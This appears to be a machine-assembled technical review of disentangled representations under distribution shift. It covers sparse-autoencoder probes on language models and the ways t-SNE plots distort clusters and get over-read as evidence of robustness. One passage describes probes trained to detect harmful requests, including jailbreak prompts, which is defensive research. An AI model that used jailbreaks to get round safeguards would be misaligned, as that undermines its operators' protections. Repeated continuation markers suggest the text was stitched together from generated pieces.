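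One can defend the theory by saying that the experiment violated its assumptions or that training did not find the right solution. Either explanation would leave the theorems valid, but neither justifies expecting current methods to work on real data, since every camera has noise and this system is much simpler than a hospital or a street. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, Gamella and colleagues revised their paper to clarify that different settings do produce different images and to correct a statement about how they scored the second method, but these changes did not reverse the main result.

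In this experiment, Gamella and colleagues themselves chose the causal relations among the settings, so they tested only whether methods can undo the process that turns factors into observations. They also measured how well the methods recovered the factors, not accuracy after a shift. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) measures that accuracy using a light tunnel, with two environments for training and a third for testing. Combining the two experiments would show whether methods that recover the settings better also predict better when the light changes.

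## Tests on features extracted from language models

Gamella and colleagues could set every light and filter in their tunnel, but nobody can set the concepts behind a sentence in the same way. Researchers therefore usually look for separate features inside a language model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, instead of training a special encoder. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. These vectors, called activations, are representations in the same sense as the codes in earlier sections.

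### Superposition

A single coordinate of an activation, often called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

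Suppose an activation has two coordinates and must represent three concepts. The model could give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, with negative values replaced by zero. If only the second concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. If the first and second are both present with strength 1, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

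This kind of entanglement is harder to undo than the rotations in earlier examples, which another rotation can reverse. No linear map can recover three independently varying numbers from two.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the concepts by relying on the fact that few of them are present at once. It rewrites an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

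Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With x̂ = x − ε(x) as the reconstruction, the basic version minimises

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|].

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how strongly. In the example with three concepts, describing the second concept with the two original coordinates takes a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while a feature pointing in the concept's direction needs only 1. The penalty therefore favours features that point in the directions of the concepts. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly.

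*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained such autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activations had coordinates, but their reconstructions still missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

Like disentangled factors, the features should each represent one concept, and their order and scale do not matter. But nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers cannot compute a DCI score. They usually have no causal model either, so they do not know which concepts could change while the others stay the same. Instead, they read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or ask another language model to describe what those texts have in common. These descriptions can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025)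 found a feature that picked out Italian concepts almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Researchers can test the weak claim, that disentangled models are easier to repair, by having a person inspect the features and delete those a classifier should not rely on. They can test the strong claim by training a prediction head on the features in the usual way and checking whether it stays accurate after a shift.

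### Deleting features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues tested deletion on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, and it mostly learned to recognise gender.

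Their repair method, SHIFT, first estimates how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's loss m on a text x:

m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x).

The researchers looked at the texts that activated each of 67 influential features, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. This intervention changes values inside the network but nothing about the person in the biography. Many of the 55 features had to do with gender, such as those that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.

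The table compares this with several alternatives. Agreement with gender is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50 per cent means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Trained only on similarities to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
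| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison between neurons and features is the most informative for disentanglement. In both cases the researchers used the balanced labels to find the 55 units that contributed most to recognising gender. Deleting features worked much better, probably because a neuron mixes gender with information about profession, so deleting it removes both. People could not have chosen the neurons by hand, because almost none were interpretable.

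The retraining step used the original data, in which every professor was a man, and the classifier still came within 3 percentage points of the one trained on balanced data. Separate features had the expected advantage here, because last-layer retraining would have required first collecting examples of male nurses and female professors.

The repair worked even though gender was spread over many features, as the earlier argument about blocks of factors suggests. But this is one task on a very small model, and gender leaves obvious traces in a biography, such as pronouns. The repair also required someone to know that gender should not matter. Someone inspecting the hospital's model might not recognise the feature for portable scanners if they had never heard of them.

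### Training probes on sparse features

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse features with probes trained on the model's raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising politicians to spotting ungrammatical sentences, and ran most of their experiments on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each task they chose the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression with a sparsity penalty to those features. The main baseline was logistic regression on the raw activations.

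The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

To avoid choosing methods based on their test results, they asked whether adding sparse probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve performance. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of training data, this method was a sparse probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding sparse probes gave no meaningful gain with less data either, even with training sets as small as two examples. This counts against one version of the weak claim, because a head that needs only a few features should learn from fewer labels.

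The experiments on distribution shift used eight tasks. Three had their test examples translated into another language. Three others altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and the last two used existing, harder versions of the tests. The sparse probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression on the raw activations.

The probes may have done worse after the shift because they had picked up spurious features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by having a language model rank the eight features in a probe by relevance and keeping only the highest-ranked one. This raised AUC after the shift by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The larger problem was that relevant features could themselves fail after the shift. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences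 but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French translation at all.

That feature is entangled because it combines a kind of room with a language, but its description, "mentions of living rooms", names only the room. English training data would not reveal the dependence on language, for the same reason that a head trained on cubes of one colour cannot learn to correct for colour. A feature can therefore appear to have a single meaning on familiar text and still fail when a second factor changes.

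### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a more demanding test in 2025. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 to detect whether a user wants to cause harm. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Other prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. To test the probes under distribution shift, they used different datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating a text in capitals.

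The researchers expected sparse probes to do better than ordinary linear probes after the shift, because a probe with few features should have less opportunity to pick up spurious correlations, but the sparse probes did worse. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 after the shift. A probe on a single sparse feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on familiar test data, but were distinctly worse after the shift. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

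Part of the gap comes from information that the autoencoder loses. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstruction x̂, which contains everything the sparse features preserve. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations when the test data were familiar, but 0.048 lower after the shift. Tests on familiar data can therefore miss the loss of information that a task needs after a shift.

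They offer other explanations too. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed the relevant ones. The autoencoder may also represent spurious patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the relevant ones. This last problem also arose in the hospital example, where a sparsity penalty kept the scanner feature and dropped the shadow feature.

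The comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse features because the researchers had used them to clean the data. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training any probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse after the shift. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written text, where a feature for punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 because the machine's texts more often ended in a full stop. However, they could also find this flaw without sparse features, by checking which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

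These two studies are evidence against the strong claim as applied to current sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence about disentanglement in general. Neither study compares a disentangled code with an entangled one that is otherwise the same, because the sparse codes contained less information than the activations and at least some of their features were entangled.

### Single-meaning features and noise

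Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, mainly from experiments on images. They call a feature monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several. They trained an image network without labels and compared its ordinary features with those of a sparse autoencoder and those of a network trained to produce no negative values, which also makes most values zero. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and fitted linear classifiers on each set of features.

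With correct labels, all three kinds of features reached 66 to 67 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With 90 per cent of the labels wrong, accuracy was 34.4 per cent for the ordinary features, 45.9 for the sparse autoencoder and 48.1 for the non-negative network. The sparse autoencoder and the non-negative network also did better than the ordinary features when the researchers added noise to the test images or used sketches and stylised pictures.

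These gains are large, but they may not come from features having a single meaning. Both alternatives also make the code sparse, and sparsity alone could stop a classifier from fitting wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half the labels in their text tasks and found no such benefit from sparse features. However, they had tuned their baseline's regularisation for each dataset, which may have given the baseline similar protection.

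The theory in *Beyond Interpretability* does not settle the matter. It compares a feature x₁ with a mixed feature x₁ − x₂ when the label says whether x₁ is larger than x₂. The measure of quality is

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the feature's averages in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. The mixed feature has the higher J with correct labels, and the single feature has the higher J once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. But J depends on the units. Doubling a feature halves its J, although a linear classifier could make exactly the same predictions by halving its weight. Multiplying J by |μ₁ − μ₀| removes this dependence, and the mixed feature then stays ahead, at 0.78 against 0.43 when a quarter of the labels are wrong. This is unsurprising, because the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the correct label.

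Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, and with a version of LoRA that forces the intermediate values in these additions to be non-negative. After training on a sentiment task, the average harmfulness score of the model's answers was 3.5 with the new version and 7.9 with ordinary LoRA (lower is better). After training on general instructions, the scores were almost equal, at 6.0 and 6.1. They measured how sparse the additions were, but not whether their features had single meanings, so the link to separate concepts is indirect.

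### Identifying the concepts

The "living room" feature raises the question of whether a sparse autoencoder can be expected to find the right concepts. According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025), this is not guaranteed without further assumptions. Classical results on sparse codes guarantee recovery only when the concepts' directions are nearly uncorrelated, which may not be true of related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness.

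Their alternative applies the earlier idea of learning from pairs to language models. They give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts out of five. If activations depend linearly on concepts, z = Ac, then the difference between two activations is δᶻ = Aδᶜ, where δᶜ contains only the concepts that changed. The method trains a linear encoder r and decoder q (each with an added constant) to

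minimise E‖δᶻ − q(r(δᶻ))‖²
subject to E‖r(δᶻ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. In practice, it limits the sum of absolute values instead.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the encoder recovers the changes in each concept up to order and scale. Training does not require labels for which concepts changed in a pair, and the concepts may be correlated. However, β must equal the true average number of changes. Also, for any given concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes to all the others.

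Taking differences removes every concept that never changes within a pair, which helps with superposition. The concepts that do change must still have linearly independent directions, so they cannot outnumber the activation's coordinates. The three concepts in the two-coordinate example would fail this condition if all three varied.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are average correlations between the learned features and the concept labels, where 1 is perfect. Gemma Scope is a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The linear probe learns from the labels.

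| Data | New method | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The new method's advantage is largest for correlated concepts, the case that matters most for spurious features. But that result comes from data consisting of single words with known variations. On the real datasets for truthfulness and refusal, the method was barely better than Gemma Scope.

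They also tested the features under a shift for steering instead of prediction. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. They used words for occupations to learn a vector that turns English into French, then applied it to words for household objects. The new method's vector brought the activations closer to those of the French words than the baselines did, while ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple methods. This suggests the new method had separated language from the topic of the words, which the "living room" feature had not done.

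In a further experiment, Joshi and colleagues gave the encoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts. Steering became more accurate, even though the correlation with the true concepts dropped substantially.

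## How t-SNE draws its picture and what the picture preserves

A language model's activation contains thousands of numbers, and even a ten-number code is hard to visualise, so researchers often plot representations in two dimensions with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. Some papers offer these plots as evidence of disentanglement or robustness. The algorithm tries to keep each point's near neighbours close to it in the plot, and in doing so discards much of the information about distances.

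### From distances to neighbours

As a small example, suppose ten points form two groups of five, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. These distances are possible in nine dimensions but not in the plane, so any flat drawing has to distort them.

For each point xᵢ, t-SNE first turns the distances to the other points into probabilities:

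p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

The numerator is a bell curve of width σᵢ, so close points get high probabilities and distant ones get probabilities near zero. If σᵢ² = 0.5, the exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368 for the four points in the same group and e⁻⁴ = 0.018 for the five in the other group. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all nine gives probabilities of 23.5 per cent for each point in the same group and 1.2 per cent for each point in the other.

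The user controls σᵢ only indirectly, by choosing the perplexity, 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. If a point's probability were spread evenly over k neighbours, its perplexity would be k, so perplexity is like an effective number of neighbours. In the example, the perplexity is about 5.1. For each point, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity, which makes σᵢ small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested perplexities between 5 and 50.

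The probabilities p(j|i) and p(i|j) can differ, because an isolated point may have a neighbour that has many closer neighbours of its own. t-SNE therefore averages the two and divides by the number of points, n, to get the affinity pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

### From neighbours to a picture

Each input xᵢ also gets a position yᵢ in the plane. The affinity between two positions follows a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

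qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

The t-curve falls more slowly than the bell curve, which counteracts the crowding that arises because a plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space. The slower fall also widens gaps. In the example, a point in the other group has e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of the affinity of a point in the same group, and the t-curve drops to that fraction of its peak only at a distance of √(e³ − 1) ≈ 4.37.

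The algorithm looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Each term in the loss is weighted by pᵢⱼ, so drawing close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the loss, while drawing distant points too close together usually adds little. For the ten points, the loss is exactly zero if each group is drawn at a single spot and the two spots are 4.37 apart.

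Comparing the silhouette scores of the data and the plot shows how much the plot exaggerates the clusters. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The average over all points ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters are hardly separated. The score is 0.5 in the data, where a = 1 and b = 2, and rises to 1 in the best plot, where a = 0.

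To find good positions, t-SNE starts with the points scattered at random near the centre and repeatedly moves each one:

yᵢ ← yᵢ + h Σⱼ (αpᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

Here h is the step size, and many implementations add momentum. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, describe the terms with αpᵢⱼ as attraction and those with qᵢⱼ as repulsion. The plain method uses α = 1, but in practice the first steps use a larger α. This is called early exaggeration, and it pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton used α = 4 for 50 steps, and van der Maaten's 2014 version used α = 12 for 250 steps.

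Exaggeration can also be used at the end of the run. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) sets α = 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps on a million images of digits, which shrinks the clusters and makes them easier to tell apart. The white space between clusters therefore depends on this setting as well as on the data.

### Perplexity, cluster sizes and gaps

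Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew t-SNE plots of simple data whose structure they knew.

| Data | Perplexity | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one 10 times as spread out | Several values | Clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one pair 5 times as far apart as another | 50 | Roughly the right gaps |
| The same three clusters | Lower values | Equal gaps |
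| The same, with 200 points per cluster | All values tried | No plot with the right gaps |
| 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions | 2 | Apparent clusters |
| The same noise | 30 | An even cloud |
| A tight group inside one 50 times as spread out | 50 | A ring around the tight group |

The first row follows from the way t-SNE chooses σᵢ. Multiplying both σᵢ and all the distances in a cluster by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged, so t-SNE expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. The third and fourth rows are a bigger problem because the perplexity that gives the right gaps depends on how many points each cluster has. Real clusters usually have different numbers of points, but t-SNE uses one perplexity for all of them.

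The false clusters in the noise appear because a perplexity of 2 gives each point only about two effective neighbours, and the algorithm gathers these chance neighbours into clumps. Someone who tried several perplexities and kept the most striking plot would probably choose the one with these false clusters. Stopping the algorithm too early can also produce a misleading plot, with clusters squeezed into lines or dots. Repeated runs gave the same overall shape for most of the examples, but a knotted loop at perplexity 2 came out as an unbroken circle in only two of five runs.

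### When separated clusters give separated plots

Despite these distortions, t-SNE provably separates some kinds of clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger require any two points in the same cluster C to have affinity pᵢⱼ ≥ 1/(10n|C|), where |C| is the number of points in C. They prove that, with suitable α and h, each cluster in the plot shrinks exponentially fast during early exaggeration until it reaches a size that depends mainly on its affinities with other clusters. The usual settings, α = 12 and h = 200, meet the proof's condition for datasets of up to roughly 20,000 points.

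Shrinking alone does not prevent two clusters from landing on the same spot, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters stay apart if, for some γ > 0, each cluster ℓ has a typical squared distance bₗ such that:

- squared distances within the cluster are at least bₗ/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of bₗ;
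- squared distances between points in two different clusters are at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two typical values.

The first condition makes the clusters roughly spherical, and the second separates them. Suppose also that there are not too many clusters and none is too small. Then, with probability at least 0.99 over the random starting positions, every point in the plot is at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

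The theorem requires much stronger exaggeration than is normally used. With k clusters, α has to be far above k²√n log n and far below n. For two clusters and 10,000 points, the lower limit is about 3,700, compared with the usual 12. But the theorem requires surprisingly little separation between clusters. For Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation of 10 and a radius of 100. Typical squared distances are then 20,000 within a cluster and 20,100 between clusters, which gives a silhouette of about 0.002. Arora and colleagues present this sensitivity as a strength, since random linear projections to two dimensions need a separation of order √d. It also means that t-SNE can draw wide gaps between clusters that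 are barely separated in the data.

Linderman and Steinerberger say that if t-SNE is run on clustered data with a large enough α and a small enough h, and the plot shows k clusters, then the data contain exactly k clusters. They say this justifies how biomedical researchers use t-SNE. But the argument assumes that the data are clustered, and people often use the plot to find out whether they are.

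### The same plot from almost unclustered data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (presented at ICLR 2026), ask what one can infer when nobody knows beforehand whether the data are clustered. Their main result concerns what happens when one adds a constant C to every squared distance. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

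The first factor is the same for every j, so dividing by the sum cancels it. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the perplexity at each σᵢ, the affinities and the loss. t-SNE therefore draws exactly the same plot from the same starting positions. Lee and Verleysen described this invariance in 2011.

Adding 96 to the squared distances in the ten-point example has a large effect on the data but none on the plot.

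| | Squared distance within groups | Squared distance between groups | Silhouette in the data | Silhouette in the best plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After adding 96 | 97 | 100 | 0.015 | 1 |

The distances in the second row are √97 = 9.85 and √100 = 10, so every point is almost equally far from all the others. A set of n points with such distances always exists in n − 1 dimensions. By combining this with a change of scale, Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but a silhouette as close to zero as one likes. They prove the same for two other measures of clustering. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 single cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

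Adding a constant to every distance changes the ratios between distances but preserves their order. In the second row of the table, each point is still slightly closer to its own group than to the other. The plot exaggerates this real difference, and readers can't tell from it how large the difference is. The clusters in Wattenberg and colleagues' plot of noise, by contrast, were artefacts of a low perplexity.

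Before running t-SNE, many people reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The invariance is then no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouettes. UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also drew the single cells and their impostor with similar clusters, though in different places.

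The invariance can be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, because random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect as adding a constant to every squared distance. Suppose someone records 480,000 additional measurements for each of the ten original points, and each measurement contains only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise adds about 96 to every squared distance, give or take 0.2. The silhouette falls to about 0.015, but the two groups are as real as before, and t-SNE recovers them almost as if the noise were absent. A low silhouette in the data therefore does not prove that the clusters in a plot are meaningless. To tell whether they are, one needs to know where the extra distance comes from.

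### Small changes with large effects

Repeatedly adding the same amount to every squared distance and rescaling the results brings all the distances closer to the same value. So any plot t-SNE can produce from a given number of points can also come from the same number of points that are almost exactly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed their squared distances by at most 1 per cent. t-SNE drew strikingly different pictures depending on the changes. They chose these changes deliberately, and random errors of the same size would not usually produce such orderly shapes. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small differences between them can determine the whole plot.

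Adding a single point can also make two clear clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. After they added one point at the mean of the data, t-SNE no longer separated them. A plot of the first two principal components still showed both clusters.

The reason is that in many dimensions the mean is much closer to each point than the points are to one another. The mean of the ten points with squared distances of 97 and 100 is at a squared distance of 44.4 from each of them. With the old σᵢ² of 0.5, a point added at the mean would get practically all of each original point's probability, leaving each with one effective neighbour. To restore a perplexity of 5.1, t-SNE has to raise σᵢ² to about 11. The added point then has 57 per cent of each original point's probability, each member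 of the same group has 5.1 per cent, and each member of the other group has 4.5 per cent. Before the point was added, a member of the same group had twenty times the probability of a member of the other group.

In the original version of the ten points, the mean is at a squared distance of 1.2, farther than the members of a point's own group, so adding it does much less harm. Bergam and colleagues note that points like this, which they call hubs, exist only in intrinsically high-dimensional data. They prove an extreme case for a perplexity of 1, in which a dataset with a silhouette of 0 and another with 0.42 have identical t-SNE solutions once each includes such a point. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but several could change its clusters considerably.

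### Clusters that the plot hides

t-SNE can miss clusters even when nobody has tampered with the data. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five real datasets, with between 58,000 and 11 million examples, that have clear clusters in their affinities. When the table of affinities is sorted by cluster, the high values form blocks along the diagonal. Yet t-SNE drew three of the datasets as a diamond full of small fragments, one as a ball and one as a tangle. t-SNE arranges the points using only the affinities, so the information about the clusters was available to the algorithm.

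On the three smallest datasets, another optimiser reached a lower t-SNE loss than the standard one, but the main clusters remained hidden. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed them clearly, although its plots had a higher t-SNE loss. The failure therefore seems to come from the loss function that t-SNE minimises, so a low loss does not guarantee that the plot shows the clusters.

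Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, which might be too low. Arora and colleagues say that a sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size, and even in the smallest of the five datasets, the largest class must have more than 8,000 members. But perplexities that high are far outside the usual range, and Yang and colleagues report that larger values blur the boundaries until only one big clump remains.

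They also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the positive theorems. In a sample of 10,000 handwritten digits, at perplexity 30, 46 per cent of within-cluster pairs violated Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed for more than half of the pairs in all nine datasets tested, whatever the value of γ. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and t-SNE can separate handwritten digits well without them. The theorems explain why t-SNE works on idealised clusters, but they seldom guarantee that a plot of real data is right.

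### Outliers

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and all the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. They prove that this ratio is at most about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset, however remote the outlier is in the data.

The limit exists because t-SNE gives every point neighbours. The probabilities p(j|i) sum to 1 however far point i is from the rest, so its affinities pᵢⱼ sum to at least 1/(2n). If it were very far away in the plot, its affinities there, qᵢⱼ, would be close to zero. Attraction would then exceed repulsion and pull the point back in.

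A point three diameters away from everything else would still be easy to spot, so the theorem alone does not rule out using t-SNE to look for outliers. But in the experiments, the ratio in the plots seldom exceeded 0.2 and was sometimes zero. One experiment used a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. In a sample of 5,050 that included 50 frauds, all the frauds were outliers to some degree. PCA kept most of them apart from the legitimate transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in.

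In the last example, Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to compute a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points placed to connect the clusters halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the five clusters intact, even though the outliers made up a third of the points in that plot.

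## t-SNE plots as evidence of disentanglement and robustness

Many t-SNE plots in robustness research come from domain adaptation, where a model trains on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. The usual figure shows the target codes scattered or separate from the source codes before adaptation, and the codes of both domains overlapping in neat clusters afterwards.

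### Four papers and their plots

Yang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Stable and Comprehensive Domain Alignment*, adapt a digit classifier from photographs of house numbers (the source) to handwritten digits (the target). They train a decoder to reconstruct source images well and target images badly, while the encoder learns to encode target images so that the decoder can reconstruct them. They compare this with DANN, an older method that trains the encoder to fool a domain classifier. From the t-SNE plots, they conclude that DANN aligns the domains but leaves the digit classifier's boundaries vague, while their method aligns the domains for all ten digits and produces much clearer boundaries.

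Accuracy in the target domain was 54.9 per cent without adaptation, 74.7 per cent with DANN and 97.4 per cent with the new method, which supports the preference for the new method. The t-SNE plots add little to this evidence because t-SNE does not take the classifier as an input. The plots therefore do not show the classifier's boundaries, and a gap between two clusters need not be where the classifier divides them.

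*Robust Ensembling Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tests a method on source images from Amazon's website and target images from a webcam. The method averages a network's weights during training to get a steadier second network, which guides the first. Sun and colleagues observe that the cluster centres in their t-SNE plot are closer together than before and the clusters are more similarly dispersed. They conclude that their method greatly improves the distribution of the features. But t-SNE distorts the distances between clusters and tends to make all clusters look equally dispersed. Accuracy rose from 93.1 per cent with the method they built on to 95.0 per cent, a real but modest gain.

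*Aggregation of disentanglement* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim. It tries to separate features that all domains share from features that help classification only within one domain, and states that the t-SNE results "prove" that the method's features form compact clusters and are uniformly distributed across the source domains. The plots show training images from PACS, the dataset with four picture styles. Zhang and colleagues avoided unseen test images because they thought the choice of dataset would bias the plot.

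They also use the plots to explain accuracy. They say SelfReg, a rival method, performs better than ordinary training because it looks more uniform in the plots, and worse than their method because it looks less compact. However, on PACS, the dataset plotted, accuracy was 86.5 per cent for SelfReg, 86.7 for ordinary training and 87.2 for their method. SelfReg did beat ordinary training on average over five datasets, but the plots are a poor explanation for that advantage because SelfReg didn't have it on PACS. On TerraIncognita, a wildlife picture dataset, their method was less accurate than ordinary training (50.4 against 53.0 per cent).

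Haeusser, Frerix and colleagues (2017), in *Associative Domain Adaptation*, are more careful. They train their network on imagined walks from a source image to a target image with a similar code and back to a source image, rewarding walks that end in the class where they began. They warn that t-SNE plots depend on a random optimisation and on the perplexity, and say that they interpret theirs "only qualitatively". They still list the plots first among four points in favour of their method, but the other three are measurements, so the case does not depend on the plots. They also acknowledge that the plots hardly show the improvement for traffic signs, where adaptation cut the error in the target domain from 4.59 to 2.34 per cent.

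### Rotating the code leaves the plot unchanged

None of these plots could show whether a code is disentangled. Disentanglement concerns individual coordinates, but t-SNE, as Bergam and colleagues formulate it, uses only the distances between codes. Rotating the codes can mix their coordinates but preserves all of these distances, so the t-SNE solutions stay the same.

In the hospital example, the disentangled code is (c, s), where c records the shadow on the lung and s the scanner. The entangled code is (u, v), with u = (c + s)/2 and v = (c − s)/2. There are only four kinds of patient.

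| Patient | Disentangled code (c, s) | Entangled code (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, portable scanner | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Shadow, other scanner | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
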